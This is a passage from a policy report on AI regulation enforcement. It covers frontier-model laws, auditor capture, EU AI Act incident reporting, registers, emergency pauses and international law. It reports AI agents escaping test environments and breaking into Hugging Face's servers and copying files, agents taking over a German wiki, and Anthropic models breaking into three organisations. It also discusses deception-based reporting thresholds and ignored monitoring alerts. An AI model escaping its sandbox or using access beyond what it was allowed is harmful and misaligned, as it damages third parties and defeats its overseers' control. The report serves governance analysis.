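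States could fill some of these gaps even under the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would preserve state laws about how people and organisations use AI. A state could require any organisation whose software makes decisions about more than a million people to name its critical suppliers and practise working without the software one day a year. This rule would apply based on how many people rely on a system rather than how much computing power went into it.

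### Cost, competition and early standards

Rules for frontier developers cost them little relative to their budgets. For a developer that spends $10 billion over three years, a $20 million audit would take about 0.6% of one year's budget. The burden is much heavier on ordinary software companies. A $200,000 compliance bill is 10% of revenue for a firm with $2 million in sales, but only 0.1% for a rival with $200 million.

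Such costs could drive small suppliers out of the market, and fewer suppliers would make correlated failure more likely. Public funding for tests would help small suppliers of critical systems stay in business without exempting them from checks. This would be better than exempting small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does from its stricter duties, because a small company's program can still run in 1,000 hospitals.

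Early standards can also be wrong. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance that led many organisations to make staff use complicated passwords and change them regularly. People responded by making small, predictable changes, and the institute reversed its advice in 2017. A mistaken standard for AI could lead developers to spend money on useless tests. It could also lead every developer to use the same test and miss the same fault.

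One reply is to let several private bodies develop tests while the government sets the results they must achieve. Gillian Hadfield, who advised California on its recommendations, has long argued for licensed private regulators of this kind. They could try more approaches than a single official test would allow. But developers might choose the least demanding regulator unless the government checked each regulator's results and could revoke its licence.

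### Political misuse and capture

A government that can block models could use that power against companies it dislikes. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, raised this concern about Trump's voluntary review (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that a secretive process could let officials use security as a pretext (Engadget, *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*). The FRONTIER Act's written reasons, expiry dates and court hearings address much of this objection, but they don't prevent informal pressure on a company that needs the government's goodwill.

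The opposite danger is capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it supervises. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the aircraft in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and the company did not fully disclose what the software could do. Two crashes killed 346 people. Approval had not prevented a fault that every aircraft of that type shared, but regulators used their power to ground the fleet until Boeing had changed the software.

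An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's advisers suggest licensing auditors and say the state should consider assigning them to companies.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that supports this idea. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were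 about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Repeat checks would also be harder to do for AI, because the chance of a catastrophe can't be measured directly like a chimney's emissions, and two experts may honestly disagree about it.

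## Enforcement: information, speed and national borders

Even a well-written rule can prevent harm only if a regulator learns of the danger, acts before the harm spreads, and has power over whoever is responsible. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days later and said it had not known about the attack until Hugging Face's announcement, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. For several days, neither the victim nor the company responsible could have told a regulator who was behind the attack.

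### Registers of systems

Regulators can't inspect a system they don't know exists. Chiodo and Müller therefore propose a public register that states what each important system does, who controls it, where it operates and how it behaves. Registering every algorithm would be impossible, so they would start with the riskiest and most widely used systems, or with only the government's own systems. Smaller companies could use the register to see which large systems their software might interact with, without having to register themselves.

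They calculate that registering 10% of systems would reduce the number of possible interactions between two unregistered systems by 19%. But a register only makes systems visible. If both Amazon booksellers had registered their pricing rules, someone would still have had to multiply the numbers in the two rules and see that the price would keep rising.

Chiodo and Müller also suggest licensing the people or companies that build and run algorithms. Applicants would have to pass a test, and regulators could revoke the licence after serious harm, as they do with dangerous drivers. Chiodo and Müller see no strong reason to limit licensing to high-risk fields, but millions of people write software, and most of it could never cause a catastrophe.

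Once the postponed rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require developers to register most high-risk systems in a European database. Public bodies will also have to register their use of such systems, but private deployers such as banks will not. The database will therefore show that a credit model exists, but not how many banks use it. A regulator would need that information to prevent correlated failure.

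### Identifying AI agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) proposes a similar register for AI agents. She points out that a lawsuit needs a defendant with a name and an address, and an agent may have neither. Her register would link each agent to a person or company that a court can reach. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so a government could stop a dangerous agent by cancelling its registration.

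Registration would work well for an agent that signs contracts or buys goods openly. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because an agent that breaks in with stolen passwords doesn't show its registration. Number plates have the same weakness when a car is stolen, though they still help the police deal with most drivers.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a danger before any regulator does. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on more general laws. The EU's whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers,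 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Protecting whistleblowers from punishment is not enough if their warnings stay inside the organisation. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases at Centrelink, wrote to the head of her department that the scheme was treating people unfairly. The scheme continued for more than two years after that. An outside body with the power to demand records might have acted on her letter.

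### Which incidents developers must report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident. It must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

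- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It also filed a report after its agents took over a disused German wiki and filled it with messages. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the wiki incident met the definition of a serious incident, because nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. The Commission has not said which article OpenAI filed the report under.

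Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 55 applies to a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one it had never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, therefore suggests the Act may have a gap. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reads the rules as not applying during testing but applying once a model escapes and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the break-in, but that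 developers may not have to report future incidents. MLex (2026) reported that some lawmakers and lawyers have asked whether the Act needs amending.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption, because a model that is attacking another company is no longer in a controlled test. But the duty would begin only after the escape, so warning signs inside a developer's own network would go unreported. The voluntary code of practice asks developers to consider such near misses when they reassess their risks, but Hennis notes that the code's reporting commitment covers only serious incidents.

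American state laws have a similar gap, since developers have to report most kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the one exception, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. It applies only if a model deceived its developer, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might fail any of these conditions, and the third looks hardest to meet. The duty to report also depends on whether a model deceived the company, which the company often can't know until someone has investigated.

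Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether an event reveals something new, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. Developers could send a short notice first and the details later, and report periodically on models they use only internally. This would produce many more reports, and companies might fear being punished for what they report. American aviation has dealt with the same fear since the 1970s by letting pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which can't punish them. The aviation regulator also usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

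### Warnings, investigations and court orders

Regulators rarely act as fast as automated systems fail. The agents that breached Hugging Face did much of their damage within 13 hours, running code on 41 of the company's servers and copying private files (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Knight Capital's runaway trading | 45 minutes |
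| CrowdStrike's faulty file, from release to withdrawal | 78 minutes |
| Much of the Hugging Face break-in | 13 hours |
| Referral of an imminent danger under the FRONTIER Act | Up to 72 hours |
| First formal EU requests, after the AI Office gained its powers | 22 days |
| SEC penalty against Knight Capital | 14 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | More than 5 years |

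Suppose a fault affects ten organisations and the number doubles every ten minutes. Stopping it after half an hour limits the damage to 80 organisations, but after two hours it has reached almost 41,000. No official can study the evidence and sign an order quickly enough to make much difference, so failures like these need automatic limits that are already in place.

Courts can act quickly. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order can usually last up to 14 days. But someone has to bring evidence of immediate harm and show that a law gives the court grounds to act.

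The Hugging Face case also gave much more warning than 13 hours. Constantin reports that in late May an OpenAI team noticed models getting out of their test environment and onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. The break-in came about two weeks later. A regulator who had learned of the first escape when it was noticed would have had around six weeks to inspect the test environment or go to court. Better reporting can therefore make a slow regulator effective against fast failures that have earlier signs.

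### Emergency powers to pause a system

Arbel and colleagues point out that a society can speed up later but can't undo a disaster, which also supports letting officials pause a system before they have proof. A temporary pause needs less evidence than a ban because it costs less. Suppose pausing a model costs its users $100 million a day, and a ten-day pause would let its developer fix a fault that would otherwise cause a $1 trillion loss. The pause costs $1 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the fault existing is above 1 in 1,000. Stopping the model for a year would cost $36.5 billion, so the chance would have to be above about 1 in 27.

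These figures leave out the harm a pause could do to hospitals and other services that depend on the model. Officials could reduce that danger by first stopping training or new uses and requiring essential services to have a fallback.

Governments can also misuse the power to block AI models. According to Lawfare, an online law publication, the Trump administration used export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use in June 2026. Alan Rozenshtein, a Lawfare editor, called these controls a kill switch in practice and said they raised serious due process problems. Officials have therefore found a way to block a model even though no federal AI statute lets them. A statute with expiry dates and court review would be safer than improvised pressure, but only if it also stopped officials from using export controls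 to avoid those limits.

*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor who worries that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically leads to a shutdown. This is a good reason not to make shutdowns automatic. A law could also reduce penalties for a developer that reports a danger promptly and voluntarily pauses the system.

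### Hadfield's legal infrastructure

Hadfield thinks new rules and powers will not be enough. If AI develops as its builders expect, she argues, it will disrupt how legal systems work. Regulators could buy a car and crash-test it, or read the patent for a machine, but the most important knowledge about frontier models is secret, and even their developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. She therefore rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology that ordinary legal methods can handle.

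She proposes a national register of frontier models as well as the one for agents. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large each model is, what data they trained it on, which tests they ran and what dangers they know of. They would not have to meet any safety standard to register. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. If officials suspended a model's registration, customers would have to stop using it.

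Her third proposal is the system of competing private regulators mentioned earlier. She expects the threat of losing their licences, and therefore all their customers, to limit how lenient these regulators become.

Registration would give officials information they now lack, at a modest cost. But the register would cover only frontier models, so it would not include Robodebt or an ordinary triage program. Hadfield also leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration status of a model it has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

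### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should build some enforcement into AI agents by designing them to refuse illegal orders, especially agents that governments use. Earlier scholars imagined translating laws into computer code, but language models can already read and interpret ordinary legal texts. Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on agents without necessarily giving them rights.

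An official who wants to break the law today usually needs help from other people, some of whom may refuse. The proposal responds to the danger that gradual automation will remove this protection by replacing those people with obedient software. A software agent that refuses to help break the law also acts before any harm occurs, which a court can seldom do.

But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without being told to, which suggests that developers can't yet make agents obey the law reliably. Laws are also often unclear, and thousands of agents running on one model may all misread a statute in the same way, as Dutch officials and judges did in the childcare benefits scandal. Even programs that obey the law can set off a chain reaction, as the two booksellers' pricing programs did.

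### Downloadable models and foreign services

A government can fine a developer within its borders for publishing a dangerous model, but it can't delete the copies that people abroad have downloaded. It can still act against businesses that use the model, cloud companies that run it and websites that distribute it. These measures work against a bank, which has premises and a licence it could lose, but they do little against a criminal with a private copy and enough computers to run it.

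Services run from abroad are easier to restrict than models that people can download. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, and most of them must appoint a representative there. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Apple's and Google's Italian app stores stopped offering the app, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's model and run it themselves.

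Collecting a fine can be harder still. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building a database of faces from photographs on the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The Commission's main power over foreign firms is its ability to restrict their access to the EU market, which threatens a large developer with European customers more than a firm that doesn't need them.

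### Whether international law already requires regulation

Some scholars think governments have a legal duty to regulate AI even without a new treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue as follows:

1. There is some chance that AI will cause human extinction, though nobody knows how large it is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action against serious and irreversible harm.
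3. This is a general principle of international law, so it binds states beyond the particular treaties that mention it.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The third premise is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal content of the precautionary principle. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to decide whether the principle was part of customary international law. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it so, but did not find that it already was. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion leaves open how strict regulation must be, so a government could claim that a reporting law was enough.

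The right to life gives a firmer basis for action against known dangers. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated this right in a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years before the explosion. If a government ignored a similar warning about software that controls a power grid, victims in countries under the court's jurisdiction could make the same kind of argument without relying on the precautionary principle.

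The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, adopted in May 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires states to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. Its rules apply directly to public authorities and companies acting for them, but states may use different measures for other companies. The convention excludes national defence and creates no court or fines. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed it, but a signature alone doesn't oblige a government to carry it out. Druzin and colleagues object that it doesn't specifically address extinction.

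The United States and China have begun talks but have not agreed on common rules. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China calls the latter simply an AI dialogue. The incident channel could still be valuable. Hugging Face spent five days without knowing who had attacked it, and a government in the same position might wrongly suspect a foreign rival.

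### What authorities have done

In August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

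The AI Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

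According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings to begin by January. They said the Commission might treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory could avoid part of the dispute over testing, but no court has ruled on it. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and had not found a breach or imposed a fine over the escapes.

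An official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Virkkunen said several American states were investigating too. Authorities have more experience with older kinds of software. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over claims that included unfair automated lending decisions. In both cases, authorities acted after the alleged harm, under general laws against unfair treatment.

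A lack of penalties can mean that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is checking. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias. The city agency responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to their December 2025 report. The agency had relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants often don't know that software has assessed them.

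Even honest inspections can give false comfort if there are too few. If one company in ten breaks a rule and an inspector checks ten companies at random, the chance of finding no violation is about 35%, even if the inspector never misses one. The inspector would need 29 clean inspections to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one company in ten was breaking the rule. Regulators should therefore publish how many systems they examined, how they chose them, and how many violations they found.
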